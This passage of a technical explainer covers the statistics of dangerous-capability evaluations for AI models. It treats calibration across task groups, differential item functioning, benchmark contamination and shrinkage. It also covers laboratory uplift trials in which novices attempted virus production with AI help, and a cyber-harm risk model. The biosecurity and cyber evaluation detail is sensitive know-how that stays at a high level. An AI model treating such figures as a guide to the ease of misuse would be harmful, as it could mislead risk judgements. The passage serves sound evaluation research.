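| All ten, pooled | 6,020 | 0.820 | 0.034 |
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 0.855 | 0.036 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 1,987 | 0.774 | 0.033 |
| SeqQA | 600 | 0.861 | 0.093 |
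| ProtocolQA | 108 | 0.620 | 0.124 |
| SuppQA | 82 | 0.709 | 0.193 |
| CloningScenarios | 32 | 0.671 | 0.126 |

Across the ten datasets, the AUROC ranges from 0.62 to 0.86 and the ECE from 0.033 to 0.193. Nine of the ten have a higher ECE than the pooled data. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares point out that the pooled AUROC is inflated because JEV's confidence partly reflects which dataset a question came from.

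However, some of the high ECEs are probably due to small samples. The ECE averages absolute gaps, so random errors within bins add to it instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model answered 32 questions spread over six or seven bins, its ECE would average roughly 0.15. The ECE of 0.126 for CloningScenarios is therefore not evidence of poor calibration. The same rough calculation gives about 0.10 for SuppQA's 82 questions, so its ECE of 0.193 is harder to attribute to chance.

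The differences matter when setting a confidence threshold. When JEV was at least 90% confident, it was wrong 3.9% of the time on WMDP-Bio, 7.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 38.1% on LitQA2, a set of questions about the scientific literature. The LitQA2 rate comes from only 21 answers (95% interval 21% to 59%), but even the lower end of that interval is far above the other two rates.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while answers to individual questions change. When the researchers rotated the order of the answer options, JEV changed its answer at least once on 37.4% of WMDP-Cyber questions, yet its overall accuracy moved by only 0.8 percentage points. When they repeated identical questions four times, its answer changed on 9.2%, so most of the instability came from the order.

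### Calibration tables with intervals

The most direct check is a calibration table with a row for each group. The designer chooses the groups before looking at the results and predicts each task's success rate without using the results under test. Each row then shows the group's average predicted success rate, its observed rate, and the gap between them with a confidence interval.

Here is a made-up example in which a new model attempts each of 340 cyber tasks once:

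| Group | Tasks | Predicted | Observed | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 160 | 60% | 70% | +10 | +3 to +17 |
| Reverse engineering | 160 | 50% | 40% | −10 | −18 to −2 |
| Cryptography | 20 | 55% | 70% | +15 | −5 to +35 |
| All tasks | 340 | 55% | 56% | +1 | −4 to +6 |

The pooled check passes easily, although the predictions are clearly wrong for both large groups. Cryptography has the largest gap, but with 20 tasks the designer can't tell whether the prediction is much too low or slightly too high.

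The right width for an interval depends on what the designer wants to know. In NIST AI 800-3, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's success rate on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its success rate on the wider population of similar questions. Even if testers measured benchmark accuracy perfectly, generalized accuracy would remain uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

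Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model has a 90% chance of solving half of them and a 10% chance of solving the rest. Its expected score is 50%. The standard errors are:

| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.1 points |

More attempts at the same questions nearly eliminate the uncertainty about accuracy on the fixed benchmark, but reducing the uncertainty about accuracy on similar questions (generalized accuracy) by more than a little requires more questions. Generalized accuracy is usually more relevant to a safety decision, because attackers can choose targets outside the benchmark. But the calculation is valid only if the questions resemble a random sample from the wider population, and benchmark authors seldom choose them that way.

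Keller and colleagues estimated benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy for 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

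NIST also used generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are regressions that treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution. GLMMs gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, the models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but their results on individual questions were more consistent for problems about simple tables than for problems about formal logic. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Grouping tasks by such labels may therefore mix easy and hard ones.

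### Testing for differential item functioning

A calibration table can show that the predictions for a group are wrong, but not which items are responsible. Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) are used to find items that are easier or harder for one group of models than for another group of the same overall ability.

A difference in average scores is not DIF. If one developer's models are stronger, they should solve more items. The designer therefore compares models of equal ability, usually with a logistic regression for each item:

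log-odds of success = β₀ + β₁ × ability + β₂ × group + β₃ × (ability × group)

The designer first estimates each model's ability from the other items, then fits the regression with and without the last two terms. If adding them improves the fit by more than chance would explain, the item has DIF. If β₂ is non-zero and β₃ is zero, the item favours one group by the same factor at every ability level, which is called uniform DIF. If β₃ is non-zero, the advantage changes with ability.

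Suppose developers A and B each have 40 models, half of them weaker and half stronger. The table shows how many solved each of two tasks:

| Task | A, weaker | A, stronger | B, weaker | B, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Firmware analysis | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Ability is coded as 0 for weaker models and 1 for stronger ones, and group as 0 for A and 1 for B. For network intrusion, β₂ is −1.39 and β₃ is 0, so B's models have a quarter of the odds of equally able models from A. For firmware analysis, β₂ is 1.39 and β₃ is −2.77, so B's weaker models have four times the odds of A's weaker models, and B's stronger models have a quarter of the odds of A's stronger models.

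Half of each developer's models solve the firmware task, so a comparison of overall success rates would find no difference. A regression without the interaction between developer and capability would also estimate a group effect of zero. The interaction matters especially in dangerous-capability testing because it can reveal a task that works normally for weak models but underestimates one developer's strongest ones.

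To test significance, the designer doubles the improvement in log-likelihood from adding both terms. The result is 8.1 for either task, which gives a p-value of about 0.017. With 40 models instead of 80 and the same success rates, the p-value would be 0.13. Few capability evaluations include even 40 models.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for DIF in HarmBench. The benchmark measures refusal of harmful requests instead of capability, but the method is the same. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic on 398 items. Their main test, Mantel-Haenszel, sorts models into ability bands and compares the two developers within each band. It flagged 13 items, and a version of the logistic regression flagged 17.

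Nearly all the flags disappeared when the researchers matched models separately on three types of item: direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Mantel-Haenszel then flagged one item and the regression flagged two. This is probably because HarmBench measures several things. If two models have the same total score but one is better at refusing copyright requests, the copyright items will look biased even if nothing is wrong with them. The same could happen in a cyber suite that combines web exploitation and cryptography in one ability score.

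However, matching within item types can hide real differences between developers. If one developer's models are unusually good at a whole type of item, the matching treats this as higher ability. Stewart and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the developers are alike.

They also compared closed models, which scored 0.776 on average, with open models, which scored 0.507. Neither test flagged any items, which illustrates that a large difference between groups is not evidence of differential item functioning (DIF).

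Differential item functioning (DIF) can change the ranking of models with similar scores. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, studied five model families on five general benchmarks. They used models from half of the model owners to find the items with the least DIF, then ranked the other half's models on only those items. The overall rankings changed little. But when two models from different families had scores within one percentage point of each other, their order reversed in 31% to 47% of cases on four benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% on random subsets of the same length and similar composition. On the fifth benchmark, reversals were no more common than on the random subsets.

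No family had a consistent advantage across benchmarks. Models of the same family also swapped places more often than on random subsets, but the effect was smaller than for models of different families. This is mildly reassuring for a developer who compares a new model with its own previous one. Comparisons with a competitor's model need a larger gap to be convincing.

The language of a question can have an even larger effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports significant DIF relative to English on an average of 48.3% of items in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, and 31.8% in MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The average shift on MGSM was 1.14 units of log-odds, or about a factor of three in the odds of success. Item difficulties estimated in English may therefore poorly predict how well a model would help an attacker who writes in Swahili.

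### When the developer chooses the benchmarks

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the results differed greatly between two groups of benchmarks. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it did not pick benchmarks because the model did badly on them.

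Two benchmarks in the suite were held out from the public: a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language. The differences between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro vary widely:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 63% | 46% | 17 |
| PortBench (held out) | 60% | 44% | 16 |
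| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 46% | 32% | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (public) | 91% | 90% | 1 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, so a mistake in running the model probably doesn't explain its lower scores elsewhere.

The pattern is what one would expect if DeepSeek had trained on material resembling the public tests, but it doesn't prove that. The held-out benchmarks also test different skills. A model that is good at exam questions and weaker at long software tasks would show much the same pattern without any contamination. And the cyber benchmark draws on challenges from an existing hacking platform, so the wide gap there is not evidence about held-out items. (CAISI also estimated part of DeepSeek's cyber score with its IRT scale.)

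A designer could separate these explanations by writing private items that match the public ones in subject, format and difficulty. If a model did much better than equally able models on the public items but not on the matching private ones, contamination would be the most likely reason. Until this is tested, developers should not assume that a calibration curve fitted to public benchmarks will hold for private ones.

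### Predicting results for unfamiliar groups

Another way to check calibration across groups is to leave out a whole group, fit the statistical model to the rest and predict the missing results. METR did this with families of similar tasks. Leaving out random items is a much easier test to pass.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compare ways of predicting whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands that a question makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each. They added a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer. For each of 15 language models, they trained a predictor to estimate the chance of success from these 19 numbers. For comparison, they trained other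 predictors, including a fine-tuned LLaMA model, on the text of the questions.

The table shows the average results, with more weight on the more accurate language models:

| What the researchers left out | Demand ratings, AUROC | Demand ratings, ECE | Fine-tuned LLaMA, AUROC | Fine-tuned LLaMA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
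| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.12 |

When random questions are held out, the two predictors discriminate equally well, but the one based on demand ratings is better calibrated. It also discriminates better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. The discrimination score of a third predictor, based on word embeddings, fell from 0.81 to 0.48 on unfamiliar benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing.

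The demand-based predictions became much less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks for reasoning models, which include the strongest models tested. The AUROC dropped from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, but only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think one cause is a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 still solved many of the questions with the highest demand ratings.

Yet the ECE for o1 on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.015, compared with 0.058 for GPT-4o. Because o1 solved 84% of all the questions, a predictor that assigned 84% to every question would also have a very low ECE, without identifying any of the questions that o1 fails. A designer who looked only at calibration would mistakenly think that o1 was easier to predict than GPT-4o. For strong models, a low ECE is reassuring only if the predictor also discriminates well.

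AI models can also make such predictions without training on the items. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read a summary of one another's reasoning and revise. Their calibration test used a single round with five copies of a language model, each playing a different security expert. The panel saw other AI agents' results on a cyber benchmark and predicted the success rate of an agent the researchers had left out.

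The two frontier models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points across three benchmarks, compared with 12 to 20 points when each agent was assigned the average score of the others. On CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 software vulnerabilities, the largest deviation was in the bin with the highest predictions. The agent there outperformed every agent the panel had seen, so the panel had to extrapolate, as testers must when a new model exceeds all earlier ones.

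### Pooling small groups towards the average

When a group has few results, its own average is unreliable, but the average of all groups may not apply to it. Hierarchical models combine the two. The analyst estimates from the data how much the groups typically differ, and the model uses this to move each group's estimate towards the overall average. This adjustment, called shrinkage, is strongest for groups with few results.

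In the simplest case, the group's own estimate gets a weight of

w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

and the overall average gets the rest. Here σ is the typical difference between groups, and *s* is the standard error of the group's own estimate.

In the cyber example, suppose the average gap is zero and the groups' gaps typically differ from it by 8 points. The web exploitation gap has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it keeps 83% of its size and shrinks from +10 to about +8. The cryptography gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so it keeps 38% and shrinks from +15 to +6. Cryptography goes from the largest gap to the smallest because its estimate is based on the least evidence.

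*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI evaluations. It is a statistical framework from AISI, with software, for analysing results at several levels at once, such as questions within benchmarks and benchmarks within domains. The framework is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with explicit assumptions about plausible values, called priors, and updates them with the data. The researchers recommend it particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which are common when each attempt is expensive.

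One of their examples also shows how group sizes can distort an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, mainly because there are more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to reflect their difference.

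The priors mattered little in that example because both domains had over a thousand questions, but they can matter a great deal for small groups. In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior in which domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. If that were the actual spread, the estimate for a group with 20 attempts would keep only about 5% of the group's observed difference from the average. A designer who copied this prior for a small top tier would largely be assuming that the tier is close to the average.

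Shrinkage can dangerously understate prediction errors for the strongest models. Suppose predictions are accurate for weaker tiers, but over 20 attempts the top tier succeeds 20 percentage points more often than predicted. With a typical difference of 8 points between tiers, the hierarchical estimate of that gap is only about 7 points. That may be the best guess if the tiers are alike, but new capabilities tend to appear in the top tier first. The designer should also report the raw gap and try several values for the typical difference between tiers.

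Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is risky with small groups, because a model with few attempts has a wide interval that may contain almost any other. A safer rule is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, such as 5 points, and to call the models equivalent only if the interval for their difference excludes larger differences.

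### Small groups and repeated testing

A group can pass a calibration test because it has too little data to reveal miscalibration. Lorenz and Fritz measured this problem by simulating a perfectly calibrated panel. For each agent, they treated the predicted success rate as the true rate, drew random successes and failures for the same number of tasks, and computed the ECE. They repeated this 10,000 times to estimate how large an ECE chance alone would produce.

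On two of the benchmarks, each observed success rate came from 40 tasks. The five language models tested had ECEs of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, all within the range that chance could produce. On CyberGym, where each rate came from 1,507 tasks, the ECEs were nearly the same, at 2.1 to 4.5 points, but chance would rarely have produced more than 0.6. The predictions were about equally well calibrated in both cases, but only CyberGym had enough tasks to distinguish the error from chance.

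By contrast, checking many groups produces false alarms. If a designer runs independent tests on 20 perfectly calibrated groups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will fail. Testing all 398 HarmBench items for DIF at that level would flag about 20 by chance, even if none had DIF.

Stewart and colleagues dealt with this by simulating 5,000 sets of results without any DIF. They recorded the largest test statistic in each set and flagged a real item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima. If the simulation is realistic, this leaves a 5% chance of at least one false flag. But their simulation for the single score assumed that HarmBench measures one ability, which they rejected in their own analysis, so some of the 13 flags may come from that assumption.

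Another option is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used it to compare error rates between datasets. The difference between WMDP-Bio and WMDP-Cyber had a p-value of 0.005 before the correction and 0.014 after it, so it remained significant.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that hierarchical models need no such correction because they estimate all the groups together. Shrinkage in these models does reduce false alarms, because it pulls extreme results from small groups towards the average. But it offers little protection if a designer tries several ways of dividing up the tasks and reports only the one with the most striking result.

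Neither method corrects for dependence between models. The 21 OpenAI models in the HarmBench analysis share much of their training, so they provide less information than 21 unrelated models would. As a result, standard tests will overstate the evidence for a difference between developers.

Stricter corrections also make real errors harder to detect. For dangerous capabilities, a designer might therefore name one or two critical comparisons in advance, such as the top tier's results in cyber, and treat all other group differences as leads to investigate. Even a single comparison needs about 200 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, assuming a success rate near 50% and one attempt per task. With 20 tasks, the gap would have to be about 31 points for the same chance of detection.

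## Does a score match what a model can do outside the benchmark?

All the checks so far compare test results with other test results. An evaluation could pass every one of them and still leave out whatever makes a real attack hard. To find out what a score means in practice, researchers have to compare it with something outside the benchmark. Biology has the most evidence of this kind:

| Outside standard | What it anchors | Newest models in the results below |
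|---|---|---|
| Human experts answer the same questions | Whether a model beats trained people at the test | 2026 |
| People work at a computer with and without AI | How much a model adds to planning and analysis | 2026 |
| People work in a laboratory with and without AI | How much a model adds to practical work | Mid-2025 |
| A model directs laboratory equipment | Whether its instructions work | 2025 |

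Standards that more closely resemble a real attack cost more to apply, and the models tested against them are older. There is plenty of evidence about how models in the top capability tier answer questions, but very little about practical work.

### Experts on the same questions

The best-known expert baseline comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 hard troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. About three dozen leading experts each answered part of the test. Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, reported that the expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. With 322 questions, the standard error of o3's score is about 3 points, so chance does not explain the gap. By May 2026, the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as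 teams of top virologists.

Once experts have taken a test, developers can compare every later model with their scores without retesting them, provided the questions stay the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses only the 107 text questions from a 279-question version of the test, on which experts averaged 21.1%. It describes the result as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

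An expert baseline compares models with experts on the test, but it doesn't measure how well either would do in the laboratory. A virologist who answers 22% of these questions correctly can presumably still grow viruses, because in a laboratory they can repeat an experiment, look at the cells or ask a colleague. A model that scores 44% may not be able to do the same, or to teach a beginner to. The questions may be easier for language models than for people with the same practical ability. This would be differential item functioning, and it would make the scores a poor basis for comparing the practical skill of people and models.

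### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with real laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, four hours of training in using language models, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had only the internet. The other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with their safety classifiers switched off.

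For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols. The core series of tasks was cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA) and producing a benign virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

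Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference was not quite statistically significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks. They chose this analysis after seeing the data. It suggests that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

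### What the test and the trial show together

The participants could use a model that had scored twice the experts' average on the virology test, but only about one in twenty completed the core sequence. An above-expert score therefore does not mean that a model can bring beginners up to expert level in the laboratory.

The results don't show whether the virology test ranks models correctly by their practical usefulness. Everyone in this trial's AI group could choose from all the models, so the trial produced one overall result rather than separate results for weaker and stronger models. To check the ranking, researchers would need to give weaker models to one group and stronger models to another.

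Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating that curve by regressing uplift on benchmark scores. They define uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. A developer could then predict a new model's uplift from its scores and run human trials only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. But one laboratory trial can't determine the slope for a single benchmark, let alone separate coefficients for several.

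The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a doubling, so AI may still have helped. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and they give a fivefold increase as an example. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs about 55 people per group to detect a fivefold increase, to 33%, and over 500 per group to detect a doubling. The groups in Hong and colleagues' trial were between those two sizes.

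In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records predicted that 27% of the trial's AI group and 12% of its internet group would complete the core sequence. That would be about nine people in the internet group, and the actual number of five could be due to chance. In the AI group it would be about 21 people, but only four finished, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. They weren't clearly wrong about the ratio between the groups, because the uplift of 2.25 implied by their forecast is still inside the trial's interval.

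### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Stronger models might change the result, depending on why the novices failed. If the novices mainly lacked manual skill, better advice would help only a little. If the models gave bad advice, the next generation might help much more.

Hong and colleagues found signs of both. The two groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone. But the models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users.

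In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the cloning task with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA and a method of joining them, needs only a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 went on to make the right DNA, which seemed to point to poor laboratory skills.

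However, many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people used pieces and a method in their final attempt that could have worked. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded, so bad plans explain many of the failures. The 41% may be too high for the whole group, because people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how the others would have done with a correct plan.

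They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. These improvements are a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but they don't replace running one.

### Evidence on newer models

Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the group behind the trial planned to publish a follow-up later that year. No results appear to be public yet, so the evidence on 2026 models comes from questions, computer-based tasks and written plans.

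Uplift seems to be much larger on computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study with eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. That ratio is well above the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval. A developer therefore can't simply use a figure from computer-based work to predict practical uplift.

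People using a model also perform worse than the model does alone. Novices using language models scored 28% on the virology test, according to Hindustan Times. They beat the experts' average of 22%, but the latest models scored about twice as high on their own. The comparison is rough, since the novices may have used older models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study also test the AI alone, which would allow a fair comparison.

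Anthropic tested whether its newer models, Mythos and Opus, help experts plan complex virology experiments. People with PhD-level training who used the models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than those with only the internet, but every protocol contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail. The testers would have found no uplift if they had recorded only whether each protocol would work, and they might have concluded that the models made experts much more dangerous if they had recorded only protocol quality.

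Models working alone make similar mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of protocol-development tasks and left 14 of 50 unsolved after ten attempts at each. It often failed because it skipped a check that an experienced biologist would routinely make, and seldom because it lacked basic knowledge. These results make the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues describe look less complete, but the benchmark's tasks may be harder than Hong and colleagues' cloning task, which they had simplified.

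A robot may follow a model's instructions better than a beginner does. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. Most participants in the laboratory trial failed to assemble the right DNA, even though they had access to models of the same generation. The two tasks were different, so the robot's success doesn't prove that the novices failed because they lacked manual skill. But it shows that a trial with novices can underestimate what the same models could do for someone with an automated laboratory.

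### From a hacking score to an estimate of harm

In cyber security, researchers have tried to connect benchmark scores to real harm through expert judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of attack. Each combines four factors:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

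The researchers first estimated the factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Nine security experts then estimated, for one kind of attack, how the factors would change with an AI system of a given ability. For the other kinds, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the ranges the experts gave.

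One measure of ability was the score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A percentage means little to a security expert, so the method converts it into a list of challenges that the AI system can supposedly solve. It ranks the challenges by how long people took to solve them and assumes that the system has solved the quickest ones, up to the number that matches its score.

If the order is wrong for AI, the experts will be judging the wrong system. Suppose there are ten challenges and a system solves six. The method assumes that it solved numbers 1 to 6. In fact it solved 1 to 4, 8 and 9. An expert who thinks that number 6 is its limit puts the chance of a successful attack at 10%. The same expert would have said 20% for a system that can solve number 9. With 50 attackers, four attempts each and damage of $1 million per success, the estimates are:

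| Factors that change | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|
| None (limit assumed to be number 6) | $20 million |
| Chance of success doubles | $40 million |
| Chance of success and number of attackers both double | $80 million |

The bottom row applies if the expert also thinks the stronger tool would attract twice as many attackers. A mistake about two challenges then makes the estimate four times too low. The estimate could also be too high, because if challenges 5 and 6 test skills that every attack requires, the system is less dangerous than the method assumes.

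The interval around the risk estimate wouldn't reveal such a mistake, because the experts give their ranges for the tasks they believe the system can solve.

The order of difficulty probably contains errors, because human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI, and agents with nearly the same score on CWE-bench solved noticeably different sets of tasks. A tester with results for each challenge can avoid this problem by showing the experts which challenges the system solved. If only the total score is available, the tester can repeat the calculation with other plausible orders and report how much the estimated harm changes.

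Once a system solves every challenge, the order no longer matters. But the experts' estimates of uplift varied more as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest systems. The simulated experts usually gave lower estimates of total risk than the human experts did, and this difference also grew as the tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

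More realistic tests could replace some of this guesswork. AISI's simulated networks, for example, can help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but not how many people will attempt one or how much damage they will do.

### The named capability or general ability?

A cyber benchmark that predicts results elsewhere may still be measuring something broader than hacking skill. A model that reasons and follows instructions better may do better on almost any test.

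Social scientists have two checks for this. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same ability give similar results. Discriminant validity means that tests of different abilities agree less. This differs from discrimination, which is how well a test tells strong models from weak ones. A benchmark called "cyber" that measured general ability instead could separate models very well and still lack discriminant validity.

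Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. They excluded eight because of saturation or formatting problems and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Capability benchmarks for different concepts often ranked the models as similarly as those for the same concept did, with the exception of summarisation.

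They repeated the check with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one Rasch model that gave each AI model a single ability and another that gave it a separate ability for each benchmark, then used both to predict held-out answers. Separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 for pairs with one knowledge benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. If knowledge and reasoning were distinct, the gain should have been largest for the mixed pairs.

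The way a benchmark is scored may matter more than its subject. Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, or grading by a language model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept. If the same is true of dangerous capabilities, a multiple-choice biology test may agree better with a multiple-choice cyber test than with practical biology tasks. A designer can check this by testing both subjects in both formats.

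But these results may not carry over to long hacking tasks. The capability benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation, and Desai and colleagues included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply.

To find out whether a benchmark adds anything to general ability, an analyst can use a partial correlation. Let *x* be the cyber score, *y* success at attacks outside the benchmark, and *g* a measure of general ability. Then

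partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xg × r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²))

Suppose the cyber score has a correlation of 0.80 with success outside the benchmark, and general ability has a correlation of 0.85 with the score and 0.90 with outside success. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between the cyber score and outside success falls to 0.15. The cyber benchmark would add very little to what general benchmarks already show.

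In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made this kind of adjustment for agent-safety benchmarks. These measure behaviour, such as resistance to malicious instructions, rather than dangerous capabilities, but the statistical question is the same. The researchers measured general ability by combining scores on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond. Across 20 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success at retail tasks in a separate agent benchmark. After adjusting for general ability, they found no significant link between task success and any of the three safety benchmarks with enough data. With so few models, though, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

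One safety benchmark, AgentHarm, did measure something beyond general ability. It tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, even after the adjustment. This is evidence of convergent validity, since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can get a good safety score because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks.

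The audit also shows that correlations based on a small group of models can be misleading. With seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The top capability tier often contains fewer than seven models, so correlations within it are weak evidence about what a benchmark measures.

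### Why a general signal can still be useful

Benchmarks of different skills can be accurate and still correlate highly, because the same advances may make models better at hacking, biology and mathematics. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not account for a general ability that raises scores across benchmarks.

A developer may also need only a ranking, for example to compare a new model with an older one. A benchmark that mostly measures general ability can help rank models, as long as dangerous abilities tend to rise with general ability. The correlation of 0.60 that Wang and colleagues found gives a rough idea of how well this might work. If both measures follow a bell curve, ranking two randomly chosen models by general score would be right about 71% of the time. It would be right less often for two models from the same tier, because their general abilities are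 closer.

The argument doesn't apply to thresholds, which require calibration. It also doesn't work well for models trained specifically for biology or security work, which may be much more dangerous than you would expect from their general ability.

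## How many failed attempts show that a capability is absent?

At a capability threshold, a developer often wants to show that a model cannot do something. If the model fails every task in a cyber-attack evaluation, for example, the developer may conclude that it lacks the ability and release it without extra safeguards. But a model that succeeds in one of every 100 attempts, on average, will also usually fail every attempt in a short test. The number of failures the developer needs to see therefore depends on how low a success rate it has to rule out.

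### The exact test

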